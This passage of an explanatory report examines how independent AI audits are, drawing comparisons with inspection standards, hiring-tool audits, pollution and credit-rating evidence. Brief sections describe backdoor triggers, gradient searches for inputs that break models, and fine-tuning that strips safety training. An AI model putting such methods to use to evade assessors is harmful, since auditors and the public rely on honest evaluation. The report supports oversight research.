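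Engineers who inspect lifts and boilers have a longer-established scheme. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, divided these bodies into three types. A type A body is not involved in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining the items it inspects. A type B body is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that is involved in these activities, and it inspects only for that organisation. A type C body also belongs to such an organisation but need not be a separate part of it, and it may inspect for other customers too. Type C bodies must divide duties so that the person who designed an item does not normally inspect it.

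A consultancy with no role in designing the ranking tool could meet the type A test on this point. The developer's internal audit department would resemble type B. If the developer also sold fairness checks of the tool to employers who use it, the team doing the checks would resemble type C. The standard focuses on self-review and conflicting roles. It allows a type A body to take a fee from the company whose equipment it inspects, so "type A" is a weaker claim than "fully independent".

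The same assessor can get quite different labels:

| Who assesses the system | Raji and colleagues (2022) | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Benbouzid and colleagues | Bogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built it | First party | First party | First party | Low |
| The company's internal audit department | First party | First party | Second party | Moderate |
| A consultancy the company hires | Third party | Second party | Third party | Low or moderate |
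| A customer | Second party | No label | Second party | No grade |
| An uninvited university team | Not usually an "audit" | Third party | Black box audit | High |

### Internal auditors, hired testers and government institutes

Many companies manage risk through "three lines of defence". As Bogen describes them, the people who develop a product form the first line and manage its risks. Compliance, risk or responsible-AI teams form the second, which supplies rules and tools and oversees the first. The third is an internal audit department, which reviews how well the other two work.

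At the ranking firm, the engineers might calculate selection rates before each release. The compliance team would require them to meet the four-fifths rule and supply the test data. The audit department would then check whether the engineers had run the tests and whether a bad result had ever stopped a release.

The audit department is independent of the engineers but not of the firm. If it discovers that the tool has marked down older applicants for two years, it has good reason to tell the directors, who want to know about a possible lawsuit, but much less reason to tell the applicants, who might bring one. Bogen notes that a company's lawyers may even resist writing such findings down because they fear a court will later demand them. A director can reasonably treat the department as a check on the engineers, but for an applicant or an outside buyer its work is still an internal assessment.

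A hired tester's work is harder to classify. Suppose the firm pays a specialist to spend two weeks trying to make the tool produce absurd rankings. If she writes a report with her own conclusions, the assessment is external. If she instead gives the engineers a list of failures, and they fix some and describe the exercise in their own words, it is an internal assessment that used outside labour. The firm could then truthfully say that an outside expert tested the tool, but readers would not know what she thought of it.

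In its early work, the non-profit evaluator METR helped AI companies develop and run tests of their models, but it said in 2024 that nobody should mistake this for meaningful oversight. Bogen therefore mentions the work under low independence, even though METR is a separate organisation.

Government institutes can be hard to classify even though taxpayers fund them. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The parties did not disclose the details, citing "commercial sensitivities". Bogen rates the arrangement as moderately independent because outsiders cannot see how far the agreements restrict the institute, and adds that it could become more or less independent over time.

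The FDA official in *Outsider Oversight* also works for the government, but a manufacturer cannot lawfully turn her away and sell the device anyway. A company can decline to renew a voluntary agreement, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much as a consultancy does, even though the company does not pay it. Testing under a voluntary agreement is therefore best classed as external. It would become fully independent if a law gave the institute the right to examine models and publish its findings without the company's consent.

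Court cases can lead to assessments that fall between external and fully independent. In 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over discriminatory housing advertisements and agreed to hire an outside reviewer to verify its compliance reports. Meta could propose a reviewer who had not worked on the matter before, but the government could object and ask the court to choose someone else. The settlement set the compliance measures, listed the information Meta had to provide and sent disputes to the court. Bogen discusses this case under high independence. Meta had far less control than an ordinary client, but its part in choosing the reviewer keeps the arrangement just short of fully independent.

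### HireVue and pymetrics

Two 2020 audits of hiring software show how much external assessments can differ. HireVue hired ORCAA for one of them after AI researchers called HireVue's use of facial analysis "digital snake oil" in 2019. The company told HR Brew that it sought independent evaluations partly to build trust.

HireVue helped choose what ORCAA would examine. The company told The Markup that the two had worked together to pick a "representative use case" that overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates took.

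According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, anyone who wanted to read the resulting eight-page report first had to sign a legal agreement. In the report, people ORCAA consulted said that visual analysis made candidates uneasy, and one worried that the system might send people with head or face coverings for human review more often than others. HireVue had already decided to phase out facial analysis by the time of the audit. Bogen points out that the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over how ORCAA described its findings.

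Anyone could read the press release with ORCAA's main finding without signing anything. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI-monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but told The Markup that HireVue, the client, was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning it into marketing. Even a careful assessor can lose control of what the public is told about its work unless the contract prevents it.

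Pymetrics made a very different contract. A client's best employees, typically 50 to 100 of them, play twelve games in its software. A model learns to distinguish their play from other people's, then scores job applicants who play the same games. Before release, pymetrics tests each model on earlier players, typically more than 10,000, whose sex and ethnicity it knows. It promises that every model it releases will meet the four-fifths rule.

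In March 2020, pymetrics and Northeastern University signed an agreement for a team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson to check this promise. The team worried that taking the company's money would raise doubts about their objectivity, but that working for nothing would exploit the team's graduate students and set a precedent that only well-funded auditors could follow. They settled on a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid before it saw the findings. Pymetrics also paid for the computing.

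The agreement kept pymetrics' source code, data and internal manuals confidential. The team could publish everything else, including results that made the company look bad, but had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem first. Pymetrics could review drafts, but the team had the final say. The researchers kept their tests secret from the company while they worked. On a web page called *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted final report and a promise not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics. That promise protected the company's secrets but, as the page describes it, did not rule out a job at pymetrics itself.

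The team asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether the models used sex or ethnicity directly, and whether doctored data or human error could let a biased model pass the checks. It also tested the assumptions pymetrics made in preparing its data, such as how it filled in missing values.

The team agreed with Pymetrics not to challenge the four-fifths rule as a definition of fairness or examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. The second exclusion could hide a large disparity. For example, with 100 applicants in each of four groups, a tool might pass 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 50 white men and 60 white women. Men would pass at a rate of 55% and women at 50%, and white applicants at 55% and Black applicants at 50%. Both ratios are 0.91, so the tool would meet the four-fifths rule for sex and for race, even though Black women pass at only two-thirds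 the rate of Black men or white women. Pymetrics favored the exclusion because it feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could itself create grounds for a legal dispute.

Pymetrics passed. The team could not get a biased model through the tests with doctored data, but it found that the software would not stop a data scientist from skipping the tests and releasing a model. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team considered reasonable.

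In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) still objected to the company's funding of the audit, to a scope they said the company had defined, and to the four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, among the paper's eight authors. The audit was published by FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing. They also pointed out that Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper, and that pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". They doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had gone against the company.

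The contract partly addresses this, because it gave the researchers the right to publish a bad result. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues also delivered a report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, whose only authors are the four Northeastern researchers. According to the conference paper, pymetrics did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. But the two sides agreed to write that paper together only after the audit, when pymetrics knew it had passed. The right to publish a bad result is not much evidence of what would have happened if the audit had found one. And by adding its employees as authors of the conference paper, the company gave up much of the benefit of having outsiders judge it.

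The audit's narrow scope may have mattered more than any of this. A later study of pymetrics' software covered 4.1 million applications to 156 employers, according to a summary by the recruitment company Classet. In roughly one job in ten, the tool selected some racial group at a rate low enough to attract scrutiny under federal rules. "They still end up with racial bias in the algorithm," one of the researchers said, as quoted in Northeastern University's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Wilson's team had checked the tests that pymetrics ran before release, on earlier players, and had warned that those players might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. It did not audit the company's later checks on real applicants, so the study's findings do not show that the team made a mistake.

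Both audits were external, since each company chose its assessor, paid for the work and helped set the scope. Pymetrics gave up more control, which outsiders can verify because the contract is public. Publishing the contract also gave critics far more to criticise, since Young and her co-authors could examine the pymetrics arrangements one by one, while HireVue's readers could not see what arrangements there were.

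### Classifying an assessment

Since the labels are unreliable, it is safer to ignore them and ask about the arrangements:

1. Does the assessed party employ the assessors? If so, the assessment is internal, even if they belong to a separate department that answers to the board.
2. Did the assessors write the conclusions? If the assessed party is summarising outsiders' work in its own words, readers should treat the summary as internal and ask for the original.
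3. Could the assessed party have turned these assessors away or picked others?
4. Did it pay them or supply anything else they needed, and could it withhold this after seeing the findings?
5. Did it help to choose the questions or methods, and what did the assessors agree to leave out?
6. Can it delay, edit or block publication?

An assessment is external if outsiders wrote the conclusions and the answer to any of the last four questions is yes. It is fully independent only if all four answers are no. If the assessors do not disclose enough to answer the questions, readers should assume the assessment is external.

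## What access does each kind of assessor get, and what can it reveal?

What an assessor can find depends on what she may examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observed that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly just sent inputs and read the outputs, and argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-authored, reported that outside evaluators of frontier models still often had limited access to the model, little technical information and only days to work.

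### What each level of access can reveal

Suppose the ranking firm built its tool on a language model that reads and scores each application. Anyone who buys the tool can test it as a customer, and might find that it gives far too low scores to two-column CVs. A customer would probably miss a small gap between men's and women's scores, because vendors often cap the number of requests and small gaps take many requests to measure. Gao, Jiang and Yan, for example, used thousands of matched pairs for each model. Safety filters also limit what users of a public chatbot can learn. If it refuses to explain how to make a toxin, they can't tell whether the model could do so without the filters.

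Black-box access can give an assessor much more than a customer's account does. Charnock and colleagues say it can include unreleased versions of the model, versions without safety training, the option to switch off the filters, and the model's written reasoning. With no cap on requests, an assessor could submit thousands of matched applications and check the four-fifths ratio for every type of job. But she would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a system behaves. If a rogue engineer had made the system give top marks to any application containing a certain odd phrase, the assessor would have to guess the phrase. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

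Some assessors can also see output probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software then picks one. Suppose an assessor asks the firm's model whether to interview a candidate, and the probability of "yes" is 0.90 when the candidate has a white-sounding name but 0.60 when the same candidate has a Black-sounding name. If the software always picks the likelier word, it answers "yes" both times and a black-box test finds no difference. The probabilities reveal a large difference, which might lead to rejections once an employer asks the tool to be stricter. The assessor can also see the 0.60 in a single response, whereas if the software picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, 100 answers would give an estimate accurate only to within about ten percentage points. However, the probabilities describe only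 the inputs she tries, so she would still miss the odd phrase.

White-box access lets her search for the phrase systematically, though she may not find it. A model's gradients measure how much its output would change if part of the input or the internal calculation changed slightly, and a computer can follow them towards inputs that make the system fail. According to Casper and colleagues, such searches find strings of apparent gibberish that human testers would be very unlikely to try.

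White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. If a separate program cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. An assessor could check in the same way whether the ranking tool can still infer applicants' sex after the firm has removed their names. A positive result would show that the tool could discriminate by sex, but would not prove that it does. The assessor might also find a preference for men inside the model without learning that the firm had trained it on the decisions of managers who favoured men.

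Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models with a small number of harmful examples, so an assessor who may fine-tune a model can find out whether a dangerous ability has been removed or only suppressed. This matters if someone might steal the model or if customers can fine-tune it. But people don't use the assessor's fine-tuned version, so testing it will miss faults in how the released system treats ordinary users. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count the simpler kind as grey-box. An assessor who reports "grey-box access" should therefore list what she was able to do with the model.

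Documents, logs and interviews can explain where a fault came from. Training records would reveal that the ranking firm had relied on biased managers, and researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. But *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that training data alone cannot settle whether a hiring tool discriminates, because developers can build both fair and unfair systems from the same data. Documents also tend to describe the design the company intended. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges that reviewing documents gives limited insight into how a system performs under stress. Logs can show that someone skipped a required check, but they omit anything the system did not record. An interviewer may learn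 that staff routinely ignore a written policy, but may not hear about problems that staff have failed to notice or prefer to hide.

Some researchers think outsiders don't always need full access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it yields evidence about the actual system. Cen and colleagues compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and full access to inspecting every component as well. They think the crash test is often more than enough, but they leave open when auditors need more.

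Much of this disagreement disappears once someone specifies the question. A black-box test gives direct evidence of whether the ranking tool selects men and women at similar rates, and it is much better evidence than the firm's fairness policy. But if a company claims that nobody can get its model to help with a cyberattack, a few thousand failed attempts are weak evidence, because an attacker needs only one that works.

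### Who sees what

Employees usually have the most access. They can read the training data, compare successive versions of a model and question the engineers who built it, but their employer decides whether anyone else hears what they find.

Outside assessors who work under an agreement get varying amounts of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with basic information, such as the topics that the company left out of the training data. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data. All three levels give assessors at least 20 working days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

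In January 2026, outside evaluators often got less than even AL1 access. Two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access. OpenAI and Anthropic had given more access to their safety filters, providing government institutes in Britain and the United States with several versions to attack and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Sometimes an evaluator gets a statement in place of data. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, and readers have to take that assurance on trust. The evaluators who now have employee-like access inside AI companies may see considerably more.

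Outsiders who have no agreement with the company can speak most freely, but they usually have the least access. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes audits by academics and journalists as typically taking place after release, with little access to data or models. Outsiders also tend to study whatever they can access. Twitter became the most researched social media platform because researchers could once collect its data through an open interface. A company can therefore reduce scrutiny by closing such an interface.

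Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them. An uninvited university team can inspect and fine-tune such a model, but it still cannot read the developer's emails.

### The chance that a fault comes to light

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, offered a definition that makes this trade-off exact. She defined the quality of a financial audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both find a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For a fault in an AI system, the equivalent is:

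P(fault is reported) = P(fault is found) × P(it is reported, given that it is found)

The chance of finding a fault depends mainly on access and skill, and the chance of reporting it depends mainly on independence. The numbers below are invented. "Reported" means that people outside the company hear about the fault.

| Assessor | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance that outsiders hear |
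|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| External, under contract | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Fully independent, without access | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Fully independent, with access | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Because the chances of finding and reporting a fault are multiplied, the result can never exceed the smaller one. Outsiders would hear of only one fault in five even if the internal team found every fault, and the same is true of the independent team without access even if it reported every fault it found. The contracted assessor does better than both in this example, without having the highest chance of either finding or reporting a fault. But if she reported only 30% of what she found, her result would be 0.18, slightly worse than that of the team without access.

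The 0.57 figure is the most optimistic because it assumes that the company attaches no conditions to access. A company can ask for some control over publication in return for access, so better access may make reporting less likely. To get better access and still report its findings, an assessor probably needs access that the company cannot withdraw.

The formula also helps an employer interpret a clean report. Suppose 10% of ranking tools have a serious fault and assessors never raise false alarms. A clean report from the internal team lowers the chance that a tool has a serious fault from 10% to only 8.5%. A clean report from a contracted assessor lowers it to 7.2%, and one from an independent assessor with access lowers it to 4.6%.

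An assessor who did no work and declared every tool sound would be right about 90 of the 100. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, discuss a similar thought experiment as an objection to judging financial audits by their accuracy. The idle assessor would score zero on DeAngelo's measure because she would never find a fault. But DeAngelo's definition concerns what the market believes, and a market that cannot see how little work the assessor did might rate her highly. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, and warn that a poor audit can create undeserved trust in a system.

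False alarms are the formula's most serious omission. If each team wrongly reports a fault in 5% of the 90 sound tools, it will raise 4.5 false alarms on average. The independent team with access would also report 5.7 real faults, so 44% of its reports would be wrong. The independent team without access would report only 1.9 real faults, which raises the share of wrong reports to 70%. The real difference is probably larger, because Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce false alarms by giving evaluators more context and more chances to repeat a test.

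The formula also gives trivial and serious faults the same weight, and doesn't account for when the report arrives or whether anyone acts on it. An internal team that gets a fault fixed before launch but tells nobody outside receives no credit, even though it has protected every applicant.

The formula also doesn't show what several assessors achieve together. If the contracted assessor and the independent team without access worked separately, the chance that at least one of them reported the fault would be 1 − (0.70 × 0.81), or about 0.43. This assumes that one assessor's success is unrelated to the other's, but some faults are hard for everyone to find.

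### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier companies, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues' levels describe only the access an evaluator gets. An evaluator with AL3 access would therefore still provide little assurance if she believed everything the company told her.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Takes on trust | Who audits |
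|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and raw output scores for one system; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company states | One organisation or small team that discloses its conflicts of interest |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Accredited organisations with cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue and disclosed terms |
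| 3: high | Years; white-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay; an oversight body reads their full reports |
| 4: very high | Continuous; all systems, hardware and sites, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Separate teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement |

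The levels are for frontier companies, but the ranking firm can illustrate them. Suppose the firm says that a senior engineer approves every release. At level 1, the auditor reads the policy and asks the engineer about it. At level 2, she picks a sample of past releases and asks for the approval records. At level 3, she can watch each decision as the firm makes it. At level 4, she considers that the firm may have forged its records and checks them against evidence that is hard to fake, such as tamper-evident logs.

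Assessors with more access must meet stricter independence requirements, because years inside a company increase the familiarity and self-interest threats, and because readers cannot check conclusions that rest mostly on secret evidence. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues therefore require the funding to come from someone other than the company.

Level 1 has the lightest independence rules and relies most on trusting what the company says. That is tolerable if readers interpret its conclusions narrowly. An example of a level 1 conclusion is that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company that shortened this to "independently audited" would be claiming much more.

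Even a correct finding can mislead if readers apply it too widely. An audit might find that a company's main public product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The company might also change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. At level 2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has released. At level 3, certificates lapse automatically when something important changes.

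Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon, and they were very uncertain about both dates.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

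Companies have real reasons to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to use output probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that leaked notes from a fine-tuning test could help criminals. Cen and colleagues expect a description of the training procedure to reveal more trade secrets than the data or the model would. An assessor who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

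Companies also have less respectable reasons for limiting access, since deeper access can expose weak performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google asserted that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also point out that developers regularly try to recruit competitors' researchers, so a company's own employees may be more likely than its auditors to take secrets to a rival.

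One technical solution is to keep the model on the company's servers and run the assessor's analysis there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because the assessor can run almost any test but cannot copy the model. She might first develop her tests on a mock version. It is difficult to decide which results may leave the servers. Releasing a small sample of weights is probably harmless, but some combinations of weights and activations could allow an outsider to reconstruct part of the model.

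This protects the company but not the assessor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure access let the company see the tests, and some require the company to approve the assessor's code. A company that has seen the tests can train its next model to pass them.

A secure enclave can let an assessor test a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. The enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that encrypts data leaving the processor, using keys the manufacturer built into the hardware, so someone who breaks into the server cannot read the data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a remote user can first verify that the enclave comes from a legitimate manufacturer and is running the expected code. The company can then supply the model, and the assessor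 can supply the questions.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Britain's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model on secret biology questions inside an enclave. The test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place. According to Brundage and colleagues, such trials had so far involved only small, non-commercial systems. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a trial with a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which answered questions from a private safety benchmark inside an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip.

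The largest models run on many chips at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 already supports enclaves on a single chip and that extending them to several chips may not be too difficult, but that nobody knows how well the enclaves would withstand a determined attacker. It estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away. Both trials kept the model's weights secret from the evaluators, who asked questions and got answers. So far, enclaves have made black-box testing more trustworthy without showing outsiders more of the model.

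Assessors can read board minutes and interview engineers, which an enclave does not help with, by working at the company's offices on its monitored computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could likewise show its most sensitive material to only two or three members of an audit team.

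Contracts can address much of the remaining risk through confidentiality clauses, liability for leaks and accounts that expire when the work ends. Confidentiality clauses should be limited to legitimate secrets such as code, weights and personal data. If a clause covers everything the assessor learns, the company can suppress a finding by calling it confidential.

Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. They also say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. For example, if the ranking firm will not show the consultancy its log of complaints from rejected applicants, even with the names removed, the consultancy should report the refusal and decline to say that the firm handles complaints fairly.

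## Does dependence on the assessed party change what assessors report?

There is good evidence from outside AI that dependence on the assessed party changes what assessors report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence, from a two-year randomised trial of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons a year and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

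This system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

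### The Gujarat trial

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the findings |
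| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings match the colleges' |

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants just within the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously good.

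The colleges' readings showed no cluster just below the limit. If plants aiming for the limit had caused the original cluster, it would have appeared in the colleges' readings too.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It did not end false reporting. Auditors under the reformed system still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while 14% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

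Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system. The same firms reported more honestly under the reform, so its effect did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

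About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, which were severe mainly when an honest report showed very high pollution. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10%.

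The trial cannot show how much of this was due to payment, because the reform changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the checks all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks could keep a higher fee and still make up the readings, and a plant that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays. They also have weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after allowing for existing trends, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have contributed.

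### Can an assessor be biased without knowing it?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, investigated whether a conflict of interest affects people who are trying to be accurate, and not only auditors who knowingly invent readings.

In one experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. For each case, they decided whether to approve the company's accounts. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

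It is striking that a few words in a questionnaire had this effect when nobody's income depended on the answers. The auditors also had reason to watch for bias, because they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.037), and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups.

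The experiment also does not show whether the auditors believed their answers. To find out, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with members of the public, 112 in each. Half played buyers or sellers of an invented company, and the other half advised them. The advisers then gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

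In one of these experiments, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same documents. The advisers probably believed what they wrote, since a biased answer could cost them the bonus. They were partly aware of their bias, rating it at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, but they badly underestimated its size. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Even an honest person who underestimates her bias this much will not correct for it properly.

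The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some got a flat fee, some got more if their client did well, and some could hope for further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even advisers on a flat fee favoured their clients. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a client affected private judgement more than money did. That may be right, but the experiment had only 56 advisers divided among six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. In the last experiment, all the advisers got a flat fee and the researchers varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their clients were less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

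These advisers had taken a side before they tried to be neutral, which auditors are not supposed to do. They are most like a consultancy that helps the ranking firm argue for its tool and then assesses whether the tool is fair. A flat fee may not be enough to keep that consultancy's assessment impartial.

### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade companies' bonds by how likely the companies are to repay them. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

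When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as one would expect if fees influenced the agency. Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out a general rise in bond safety as the explanation.

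But S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the change and finds that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It proposes that a contract with the issuer gives an agency more private information. If so, some of the higher ratings were deserved.

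Both accounts could be partly true, because an agency can learn more from a client and still assess it too favorably. The same may be true of an assessor contracted to evaluate an AI system.

Payment from someone other than the assessed party can also bias an assessment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Similarly, an employer that commissions an assessment of the ranking tool after buying it may hope to hear that it made a good choice.

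### Factory inspections and auditor rotation

Many clothing and electronics brands pay private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits by one auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. On average, an audit reported 6.5 violations.

Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 0.6 per inspection, when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. Auditors reported 4% fewer when at least one member of the team had inspected the factory before. The study compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between good and bad factories do not explain these results. The brands usually decided who would pay, so it is unlikely that factories offered to pay when they expected to do well.

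Still, nobody repeated these inspections as the colleges did in Gujarat, so there is no direct proof that the missing violations existed. Training also mattered. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, a larger difference than the one associated with who paid. A brand that insisted on paying for inspections but accepted poorly trained inspectors could easily get worse reports.

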